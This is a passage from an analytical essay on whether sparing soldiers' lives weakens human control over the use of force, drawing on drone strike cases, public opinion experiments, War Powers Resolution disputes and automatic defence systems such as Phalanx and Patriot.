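The 2007 roadmap is similarly mixed. It credits uncrewed systems with relentless pursuit of the enemy and with removing the threat of "injury, capture, or death" to friendly forces, but regional commanders most wanted them for reconnaissance. The procurement record therefore shows that crew safety was a real motive, alongside endurance and speed, but nobody can say with much confidence how many Reapers the United States would have bought if it had valued pilots' lives less. According to the Hoover Institution, MacDonald said at the book's launch that the belief about casualties had played a central role in early interest in uncrewed systems, and Schneider added that later research had cast doubt on that belief.

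### Who stood behind a Reaper strike

A Reaper's pilot sat next to a sensor operator, who aimed the camera and the laser that guided the missile. These crews usually worked in the United States, many in Nevada. A second crew near the runway overseas handled take-off and landing, because the satellite link added a delay of a second or more, which was too long for landing a plane. An intelligence coordinator connected the crew in the United States to analysts at other bases, who watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat window.

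A commander in an operations centre, rather than any of these people, normally had the authority to order a strike. The commander could consult a military lawyer and specialists who estimated the likely damage to nearby buildings and people. If soldiers on the ground were in a fight, their own commander could approve an attack, and a controller trained to direct aircraft would pass the instructions to the crew. An urgent strike could therefore involve far fewer people than a planned one.

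Sauer and Schörnig give a figure of up to 170 people for one drone, but most of them repaired engines, ran communications or worked other shifts. A mechanic doesn't help judge whether a man carrying a long object has a rifle or a shovel, so the staffing figure is weak evidence of how well anyone controlled the aircraft's weapons.

The Air Force also had too few drone crews. General Hawk Carlisle, the head of Air Combat Command, told senators that it had filled only about 83 percent of its drone pilot positions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Demand had risen so quickly that his pilots flew only operational missions, although he wanted at least a quarter of them in training at any time.

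By Article 36's requirements for human control, the Reaper looks better than the crewed jets over Kosovo on time, the power to intervene and at least the possibility of holding someone responsible. A Reaper crew had far more time than a fighter pilot, who soon needed fuel, and could hold fire without risking their own lives. Several people could object before a launch, and the sensor operator could sometimes steer the missile into an empty field during its last seconds. Investigators could also examine the recorded video later.

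The comparison is harder to make for understanding. Drone crews complained that watching the ground through the camera was like looking through a drinking straw. They could follow one car closely and miss the family around the corner. The analysts and the commander saw the same video, so a misleading picture could mislead all of them at once, and their judgments were not independent checks. The Marines who distrusted remote aircraft similarly worried that someone thousands of miles away would not grasp where everyone was.

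The most direct comparison comes from Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses who had access to classified American data. He found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Drones and jets may have received different kinds of missions, and outsiders cannot check classified data, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. Lewis pointed to crew training rather than the machines. Training in avoiding civilian harm had to compete for time with the demand for more flights. This closely resembles Carlisle's staffing problem, and it means that an air force can have a person in the loop at every stage and still make worse decisions because those people are overstretched.

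### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who the targets are. Officials approve the attack because they see people on screen doing things they associate with militants, such as training with weapons or travelling in an armed convoy. The CIA began using such strikes widely in Pakistan in 2008, under George W. Bush, and continued them under Barack Obama.

People made every one of these decisions, so human control was at its strongest by the in, on and out of the loop scheme. But the quality of each decision depended on the signature, and many signatures were poor. In north-west Pakistan, many men who belonged to no militant group carried rifles. American officials told *The New York Times* in 2012 that some in the State Department joked that the CIA saw a terrorist training camp wherever three men did jumping jacks. The same report described a casualty count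 that treated all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counting this way makes it hard to find out how often signatures are wrong.

Long observation did not always reveal who was at a target. In January 2015 an American drone strike on a compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Officials had not known which individuals were inside. Obama said afterwards that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led them to believe that no civilians were there, but an overhead camera cannot show a prisoner who never comes outside.

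A signature strike is uncomfortably similar to the Harpy's attacks on anything that emits the right radar signal, because in both cases a match with a general description is enough. A person applying the description can still notice a child or a wedding party and stop, which the Harpy cannot do. How much the person adds depends on whether anyone in the chain is looking for reasons not to fire.

Secrecy also weakened the requirement that people answer for the result. For years the government would not officially acknowledge the CIA's campaign in Pakistan, so survivors had nobody to complain to, and even Americans could rarely learn who had approved a particular strike. Secret CIA strikes by crewed bombers would have created the same problem. But the agency could hardly have flown pilots over Pakistan for years without one being shot down or captured, which would have made secrecy impossible.

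### Kabul, August 2021

On August 26, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Commanders expected another attack within days, and intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On August 29, Reaper drone crews followed one around the city for about eight hours. The driver stopped at a building that analysts linked to Islamic State, picked people up and dropped them off, and loaded containers that looked like they might hold explosives. When he pulled into a courtyard near the airport, the commander approved a strike and a Reaper fired one missile.

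The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first called the attack a "righteous strike". Journalists in Kabul reconstructed Ahmadi's day, and on September 17 the Pentagon admitted that it had killed ten civilians.

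Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and found no violation of the law. He blamed confirmation bias (reading new information as support for what one already believes) and communication failures. Once the team had decided this was the car, each ordinary stop looked like part of a plot. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought viewers could easily miss the child in real time. He recommended that future strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the group's conclusions, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

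This case shows that casualty aversion can affect human control even when the weapon is not autonomous. The Reaper crews were safe, but thousands of American troops at the airport were in danger, and the military treated the attack as self-defence on their behalf. Thirteen troops had been killed three days earlier, so letting a possible car bomb through must have seemed far worse than a mistaken strike. The team watched for eight hours but had very little time to decide whether to fire. People stayed in the loop throughout, but the urge to protect soldiers influenced how they judged what they saw.

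The withdrawal had also left fewer Americans and Afghan partners in the city who could have gone to look, or asked Ahmadi's employer about him. Soldiers on the ground are vulnerable, but they also gather information, so withdrawing them made the people deciding whether to strike depend more on the drone's camera.

Kabul and the signature strikes refute the common assumption that civilians are safe from a weapon as long as a person gives the order. They don't show that remote crews usually erred, because the public hears about disasters but seldom about attacks that a careful crew called off.

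### What changed

In the American drone wars, soldiers were kept out of danger, but people still decided whether to fire. If anything, more people took part in the decision, since a video feed can go to an analyst in Virginia and a lawyer in Qatar as easily as to a pilot in Nevada. Warner's mandate and twenty years of buying Predators and Reapers fit the second link in the claim, that casualty aversion at least partly affects what armed forces buy. They provide almost no support for the third, that casualty aversion favours autonomy over remote control.

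Drones changed the conditions under which people made decisions. Crews and commanders could wait, and had less excuse for haste unless someone else's life was at stake. They relied more on images than on witnesses. Presidents could continue a campaign for years with hardly any American deaths, and could more easily argue that legal limits on starting wars did not apply.

Distance also made it easier for a government not to know what its weapons had done, and not only with drones. In 2017 the United States, Britain and France helped local fighters retake the Syrian city of Raqqa with air and artillery strikes. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars spent two years investigating on the ground and studying satellite images and social media posts, and listed more than 1,600 civilians whom the strikes had reportedly killed. The coalition accepted 159 of those deaths, as E-International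 Relations recounts. Different standards of evidence explain some of the gap. But the coalition had relied mainly on what it saw from the air and declined to investigate on the ground, which limited what its commanders could learn from their mistakes.

The wars against al-Qaeda and the Taliban also suited remote control unusually well. The enemy had no air force, few weapons that could reach a Reaper at its normal altitude, and little ability to jam a satellite link. An operator in Nevada could therefore take hours over a decision.

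## Do weapons that spare soldiers make it easier to go to war?

The crew and commanders behind a Reaper strike decided whether to fire a missile, but not whether the United States should be fighting in Pakistan or Yemen. In a democracy, that decision belongs to elected leaders, who answer to a legislature and ultimately to voters. The political scientist P. W. Singer, quoted in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018), argues that politicians take war less seriously when they can avoid the political consequences of sending condolence letters. If he is right, a weapon that spares soldiers can weaken democratic control over war even when a person approves every shot.

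This question is hard to answer from history, because nobody can count the wars that presidents would have started if they had feared casualties less. Researchers have therefore asked people about hypothetical attacks.

### Drones or paratroopers

*Public Opinion on the Use of Force* (Wakeman, 2012) describes an early experiment by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh with 1,248 Americans recruited online. Each person read one of four versions of a news story about a planned attack on terrorist camps in Yemen. The basic version described a drone strike with no American casualties, no civilian deaths and a high chance of success. The other versions described a raid with about 25 American casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, and a drone strike that would kill civilians. Civilian deaths seemed to reduce support most. But the raid differed from the basic version in both the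 weapon and the casualties, so Walsh could not tell which of them reduced support.

For their book, Walsh and Marcus Schulzke varied the weapon more carefully. All respondents read that al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and had recently tried to bomb an American airliner. Each respondent then read one of three randomly chosen plans of attack. In the first, drones would fire missiles at the bases, with no risk to American personnel. In the second, aeroplanes would drop bombs, and the militants probably had no weapons that could reach them. In the third, paratroopers would attack, with no mention of the danger. Respondents rated the plan on a seven-point scale from definitely not attacking to definitely attacking. The researchers gave the same survey to a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults and to 1,202 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs.

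Large shares of the respondents backed the attack whatever the weapon. In the representative sample, the odds that someone gave the plan the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. The share of people giving that rating would fall by less than 28 percent. If 40 percent of those who read about drones had chosen it, for example, about 32 percent of those who read about paratroopers would have done so. The difference was only weakly significant until the researchers adjusted for traits such as age and party. It was somewhat larger in the online sample.

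There was no reliable difference between drones and crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke think that Americans have come to see all air warfare as fairly safe because their air force has dominated every recent opponent. If they are right, sending crewed aircraft against an enemy that cannot reach them removes the fear of casualties as much as using drones does.

Respondents expected many more American casualties from the paratroopers' attack than from the drone attack, but thought the two were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. This suggests that casualty aversion explains the gap in support, although the drone story had practically told respondents to consider the risk to soldiers. The researchers therefore cite another of their experiments, which varied several features of an attack at once and did not mention that risk. Ground troops still received less support than drones.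 Support also fell as civilian deaths became more likely, and people preferred attacks on terrorists to humanitarian interventions or attacks on foreign states.

Walsh and Schulzke doubt that effects of this size often decide whether a country goes to war. But their Yemen scenario may understate how much drones raise support for war. People readily support attacking Al Qaeda, Islamic State had inspired attacks in the United States, France and Belgium over the previous year, and the scenario offered no peaceful alternative. A few percentage points would matter more if opinion on an intervention were evenly split.

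### What people read into a drone

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that even this modest effect may be an overestimate. Leaders may send drones where ground troops would be in exceptional danger, so people may infer something about the conflict from the mention of a drone. Those who read about paratroopers may imagine a different enemy or a longer war than those who read about drones. The two groups then disagree about the attack partly because they are picturing different situations.

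In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led respondents to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Weather is unrelated to the enemy's strength or the mission's importance, so respondents had less reason to infer anything from the choice of weapon. Support no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

This is surprising, because paratroopers are in more danger than a drone crew whatever the reason for sending them. If people simply disliked expected casualties, some of the gap should have remained. The weather story may have made the ground attack sound safer, because it implies that commanders find either option acceptable. Failing to find a difference also does not show that none exists. Still, Walsh helped to produce both sets of results, and the later ones remove much of the experimental support for the idea that Americans will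 back a war because it is fought with drones.

Europeans seem to respond in a similar way. In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) ran four surveys with 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. They wanted to include countries that face indirect threats (such as terrorism from nearby regions), countries with a war next door, and countries that have international influence but usually avoid using force. In each scenario, the respondent's own government retaliated alone for a fictional terrorist attack. People in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, and ethical objections to drones reduced that support. Extra information about saving soldiers' lives made no significant difference.

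Respondents may have already known that drones protect soldiers, so a reminder would add little. Or they may have liked drones for another reason, such as their reputation for precision. Either way, people can prefer drones to troops for a given attack without wanting more attacks, and only wanting more attacks would lower the threshold for war.

However, presidents order strikes, and one who overestimates voters' aversion to casualties, as American elites did in the 1990s, might start a war with drones that he would not have started with soldiers. This could happen even if using drones hardly changed public support for the war.

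### Bargaining when one side loses only machines

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) considers how enemies bargain and largely leaves public opinion aside. He starts from a standard theory of war that owes much to the political scientist James Fearon. According to this theory, both sides lose lives and money in a war and usually end it with some settlement, so both would gain by agreeing on that settlement without fighting.

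Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and the stronger would on average win 60 of it by fighting. If each side's losses in a war are equivalent to 20, the stronger state should accept any share above 40. The weaker state would end up with 20 on average after a war, so it should let the stronger one have up to 80. Both prefer any deal that gives the stronger state between 40 and 80 to war. Now suppose the stronger state replaces its soldiers with machines and its losses fall to 5. It will reject any share below 55, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 40 points to 25.

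States can still reach a deal, but they bluff and misjudge each other, and a narrower range of acceptable deals leaves less room for mistakes. Gartzke therefore expects wars to become more frequent as states lose less by fighting. This doesn't always follow, because the weaker state may see that its opponent would now lose less in a war, and give in sooner.

Gartzke also expects these wars to settle fewer disputes. Fighting ends disputes partly because each side learns how strong the other is and how much it is prepared to suffer. A battle between machines may reveal who has the better machines, but a government that has lost only equipment has not shown how much it would sacrifice, and it can try again. An opponent who wants to force a concession must inflict a more painful loss, and Gartzke fears that this will increase the temptation to attack civilians. He also predicts that automation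 will benefit ground forces most, because the need for human judgement in the line of fire has so far limited how many soldiers machines could replace. He thinks this might even reverse the decline of wars over territory.

Gartzke calls these ideas speculations, and there has never been a war without human combatants. The American drone campaigns fit part of the argument, since they went on for years without a settlement. They are weak evidence for the part about civilians, because al Qaeda was murdering civilians long before the United States armed its Predator drones.

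### Sixty days

American law provides more concrete evidence. In 1973, after years of war in Vietnam and President Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without congressional approval must report this within 48 hours. The president must then withdraw them within 60 days, with a possible extension of 30, unless Congress authorises the operation. Members of Congress who dislike a war therefore only have to withhold approval to end it, rather than win a vote against it.

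The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* quotes the House committee that worked on the bill. The committee chose the word because it was somewhat broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation before anyone had fired. Two years later, government lawyers gave Congress a narrower reading that required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. A drone's crew is not exchanging fire with people who cannot hit it, so under this reading, strikes by remote-controlled weapons might not count as hostilities.

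President Obama used that opening in Libya. In March 2011 the United States joined a campaign, authorised by the UN Security Council, to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. The War Powers Reporting Project's *Report 20110321A* classifies the president's first letter to Congress as a report of hostilities. Congress had not authorised the operation by the sixtieth day, May 20, but it continued. On June 15 the White House said that American forces were not in "hostilities" as the law meant the term. According to JURIST's *Obama releases report justifying actions and cost in Libya* (2011), the White House said there was no sustained fighting, no exchange of fire, no ground troops, and no American casualties "or a serious threat thereof".

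Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before the Senate two weeks later. *Libya and War Powers* (Koh 2011) relied on a combination of four facts: American forces had a limited, supporting role in a NATO mission; they were exposed to little danger; the risk of escalation was low; and the United States was using limited means, which included missile strikes by Predators. Koh stressed that the argument applied only to these unusual circumstances. The Pentagon was giving "danger pay" to crews who flew over Libya, but Koh argued in a footnote that this didn't show they were in hostilities, because troops in Greece and dozens of other countries received similar pay and nobody thought those troops were in hostilities.

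Some congressional leaders agreed with Obama. John Kerry, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said, "No American is being shot at." His committee nevertheless approved a text, with bipartisan support, stating that the Libya operations, including the drone strikes, did constitute hostilities. The Republican speaker of the House, John Boehner, said on June 1 that Obama had met the law's requirements, but later wrote that he would be in violation unless he obtained authorisation or withdrew. The Washington Times (2011) reported that House members from both parties had sued to stop the operation. Even the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions for the executive branch, had disagreed with the position Obama adopted.

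Lawyers also asked how the United States could be in an armed conflict, as the administration accepted, without being in hostilities. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought Koh struggled with this objection. In written answers published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2011), Koh said "hostilities" has one meaning in the international law of war and another in the War Powers Resolution. Lawyers often define a term differently for different purposes, but Congress had picked "hostilities" because it seemed broader than "armed conflict".

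In 2025 the Trump administration made a simpler version of the argument. On September 2 American forces began striking boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, killing people the administration accused of smuggling drugs. The White House reported the first strike to Congress on September 4, so the 60-day limit ran out on November 3. Roll Call's *WH* (2025) reported that the strikes had killed 64 people by then. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had told a few lawmakers that the operation did not amount to hostilities.

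In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, a senior official argued that even the broadest reading of the law covers only operations that put American forces in danger. Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, and the crews of the targeted boats could not reach the Americans.

Koh's argument had relied on four facts, including a UN mandate and a supporting role for American forces. The new argument relied almost entirely on the safety of American personnel. By that reasoning, a president could bomb people indefinitely without asking Congress, as long as the targets could not hit back.

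Just Security lists several objections. Presidents of both parties had reported attacks from a safe distance as hostilities, including Bill Clinton's cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and Trump's own strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. The administration had also reported the first boat strike, and the method had not changed since. It also said it was in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which raised again the problem that had troubled Koh. And a Congress angry about the bombing of Cambodia can hardly have meant to exempt bombing. *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of “Hostilities”* (2026), from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, adds that the Constitution's framers gave presidents a limited power of defence and made no exception for wars in which few Americans were likely to die.

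These objections seem much stronger than the administration's case, but they have not stopped the strikes. The Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, joined its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, in asking for the legal rationale. A Senate resolution to block the strikes failed. Even a successful one would face a veto, because a 1983 Supreme Court ruling is widely thought to have left Congress unable to order a withdrawal by simple majority. In September 2026 senior House Democrats introduced another resolution (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026). In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (December 1, 2026), Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, urged Congress to use the annual defence bill instead.

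Harrison (2026), in *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder*, argues that the debate about war powers misses the point because the president is ordering summary executions, which no vote in Congress could make lawful. If so, the dispute over "hostilities" matters less, but it still shows how an administration can use the safety of its own forces as grounds for avoiding legislative control.

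Presidents can also escape the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit when Americans are dying. Congress had not authorised the war with Iran when the 60 days ran out. As Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) recounts, Trump conceded that there had been hostilities but told Congress on May 1 that a ceasefire on April 7 had ended them, even though the navy was still enforcing a blockade. Ronald Reagan had treated ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with a fresh 60-day clock. Presidents therefore don't need weapons that protect soldiers to avoid the law, but these weapons give them an extra argument, which is especially useful in a long campaign because it doesn't require a ceasefire or a pause.

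The argument that sparing soldiers makes it easier to go to war depends on where the crew is, and a remote-controlled drone already keeps its crew out of danger. Letting the drone choose its own targets would not make the crew any safer, so by this argument a president would not find it any easier to go to war.

### Wars worth fighting

The philosophers Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that a lower threshold for war can be an advantage, because fear of casualties also prevents wars that would save people. Di Nucci (2017) sets out their argument in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*. Beauchamp and Savulescu believe that casualty aversion helped keep the Clinton administration out of Rwanda during the 1994 genocide and made the intervention in Kosovo less effective. In their view, drones could make governments more willing to intervene, and more effective when they do.

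Kosovo is the more convincing example, since an aircraft that can wait and look closely might have spared the refugees near Djakovica. In Rwanda, neighbours and militias did much of the killing with machetes, and it is hard to see how anyone could have stopped them from the air. Protecting people in such a massacre usually takes soldiers on the ground, and a casualty-averse government would still be reluctant to send them.

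Di Nucci accepts that drones might make some good interventions possible, but says this doesn't settle whether a lower threshold for war is good overall. That also depends on the other violence that becomes easier. Walsh and Schulzke's results are discouraging, because their respondents preferred attacks on terrorists to humanitarian missions. A president looking for popular uses of drones would probably use them more often to bomb terrorist camps than to prevent massacres.

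Di Nucci also questions whether saving soldiers is what makes drones tempting. In a 2013 speech, Obama defended them partly by arguing that other operations could make Americans look like "occupying armies". Foreign governments may tolerate drones more readily than troops, and journalists find drone attacks harder to cover. Either factor could lower the threshold for war even if presidents cared nothing about casualties. Drones could also lower the threshold while increasing a country's own losses, if enemies who cannot reach its troops attack its civilians instead.

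Libya is probably the closest real example of what Beauchamp and Savulescu want. Koh told the Senate that the intervention had helped to prevent an imminent massacre in Benghazi, and no Americans had died in it. But the intervening countries had little control over what followed, and Libya later fell into civil war. Even so, someone can think the operation was right without accepting the theory that it fell outside the War Powers Resolution. Koh eventually asked the Senate to authorise it, and a president with a good case for a rescue could ask before the 60 days run out.

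## Where has protecting troops already led to automatic fire?

The crew of a warship under missile attack may die while someone decides whether to shoot, whereas a Reaper drone's crew is equally safe whether a person or a computer picks the target. On January 30, 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired an anti-ship missile at the American destroyer USS Gravely. The missile got within a nautical mile before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

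### Guns on ships, launchers on tanks

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun for stopping missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it was first installed in 1980 and can by itself search for a target, track it, fire at it and check whether it has been destroyed. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, which empties a full magazine in about 21 seconds.

According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, the gun's computer selects targets by checking whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. Guns of this kind seldom carry equipment for recognising friendly aircraft. The operator can adjust the speed limits and stop an attack, and a commander decides when to switch the gun on. SIPRI assumes that crews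 normally stay on the loop, though navies publish little about their rules. A person is in the loop when the gun is used against small boats and helicopters, which the Navy added as targets in a 1999 version.

A land version of Phalanx shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, according to *CIWS Phalanx Tests*. People on a base under mortar fire have as little warning as a ship's crew.

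Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. The best known is Israel's Trophy. Its radar detects an incoming rocket or missile, a computer works out whether it will hit the vehicle, and a launcher fires a blast of projectiles at it. SIPRI catalogued 17 such systems, and all of them complete this process without human input. The crew can override the system or turn it off, but cannot judge each shot.

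Israel clearly developed active protection partly to save crews. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Trophy Active Protective System*, it sped up this work after losing tanks and other armoured vehicles in the 1973 war and in Lebanon in 2006. Israel reported far fewer losses in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks carried Trophy, although the wars differed in other ways too.

But the Soviet Union was the first to use active protection, fielding Drozd in Afghanistan in the 1980s. The United States pioneered the technology but went without it for decades. SIPRI attributes American reluctance partly to the very short reaction times and partly to the danger that the explosive projectiles pose to civilians and friendly soldiers near the vehicle. Active protection can therefore transfer risk from the people inside a tank to the people around it. The US Army began an urgent programme to fit Trophy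 to its Abrams tanks in 2017, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. It is now adding another Israeli system to some of its Bradley fighting vehicles, according to The War Zone's *Marine Amphibious Combat Vehicles To Get Missile-Swatting Active Protection Systems*. If casualty aversion made democracies quicker than other states to accept automatic fire, one would expect the United States to have fielded active protection before the Soviet Union.

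### How many seconds?

A simple formula gives the longest time anyone could have to react:

time = distance / speed

A common rocket-propelled grenade flies at up to about 300 metres per second. Fired from 100 metres away, it hits the tank after 100 / 300 = 0.33 seconds, or slightly longer because it starts more slowly. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of one type of Houthi cruise missile at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or 306 metres per second. The other speeds in this table are typical round figures.

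| Attack | Distance | Speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank | 100 m | 300 m/s | 0.3 s |
| The same grenade from further away | 300 m | 300 m/s | 1 s |
| Guided anti-tank missile | 2,500 m | 250 m/s | 10 s |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 1,852 m (one nautical mile) | 1,000 m/s | 2 s |
| Houthi cruise missile | 1,852 m | 306 m/s | 6 s |
| The same cruise missile | 12,900 m (eight miles) | 306 m/s | 42 s |

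A person waiting for a light to come on needs about a quarter of a second to press a button in response. Recognising something unexpected and choosing what to do about it takes longer, often a second or more. A tank crew therefore has no time to approve or veto a shot at a rocket fired from close by, and can only decide whether to switch the defensive system on. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. Even a machine about as fast as a person pressing a button would thus be too slow for closer attacks.

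A sailor can press a button within six seconds, but the shells need some of that time to reach the missile, and its wreckage can still hit the ship if it is destroyed too close. The remaining seconds are too few to check whether the object is really a friendly aircraft, so a veto is possible mainly for someone who already had doubts.

It takes as much thought to veto a shot sensibly as to approve one. But if nobody acts in time, the missile hits the ship when the crew must approve the shot, whereas the gun fires when they can only veto it. This is the best argument for letting Phalanx fire automatically, and it doesn't depend on computers having better judgment than sailors.

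At eight miles, by contrast, the crew has 42 seconds, enough for a quick human decision. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes a report that American destroyers had intercepted earlier Houthi missiles at that distance or more. Task & Purpose reported that the crew of another destroyer, USS Carney, still had only seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it. Automatic fire is the Navy's last resort when slower defences have failed, and better defences further out would reduce the need for it.

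### Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, usually gives people more time to respond than Phalanx or Trophy. It is also in heavy demand. The United States and its allies fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026).

Patriot needs a person to authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for decades, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when accepting a high risk of error made sense (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Patriot operates in lower airspace full of friendly planes.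 The Army originally advised against using the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley thinks success in that war made the Army complacent.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

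The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from America, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal.

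The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the term refers to the battery being cut off from headquarters. According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile, so a person was apparently in the loop. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

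The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known that Iraq would fire no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, as The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported. The American investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

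### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone readied the launchers.

Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, had written home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. On April 2 he was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission over Baghdad. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, and seconds later another battery did too. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

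The officer directing the engagement then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and White died.

The published accounts differ slightly. Central Command's summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. CNA (2018), a report by the research centre where Larry Lewis studied drone strikes, supports Hawley's version, in which readying the launchers was enough to fire them. But CNA says that the Patriot system misclassified White's jet as a ballistic missile, while Hawley thinks radar interference created a false track and the Patriot missile, finding no target there, homed in on the jet. An early warning aircraft had been reporting the jets as friendly all along, but the operator had not been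 following its reports and did not examine the track before giving the order.

It was just as unclear who was responsible. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not describe the violations. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to abort the missile, but Central Command announced no disciplinary action. In Hawley's view, the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

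### A small error rate

Patriot killed three allied airmen while protecting troops on the ground, but it also defended against missiles as the Army intended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were therefore attacks on friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, so Patriot attacked only about one in 20,000. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and when real targets are so rare, even a very small error rate can mean that a large share of attacks are mistaken. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It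 recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and sharing radar data better.

The Air Force reacted faster, forbidding Patriot units after White's death to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that permission often came too late to stop a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles. Without automatic fire, troops can thus be left undefended, which is why the Army had wanted it.

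The Army later added more oversight of launch decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. The head of the RAF's Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended that every aircraft's identification signal be tested after take-off. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training substantially longer and still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software.

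### Trusting the screen

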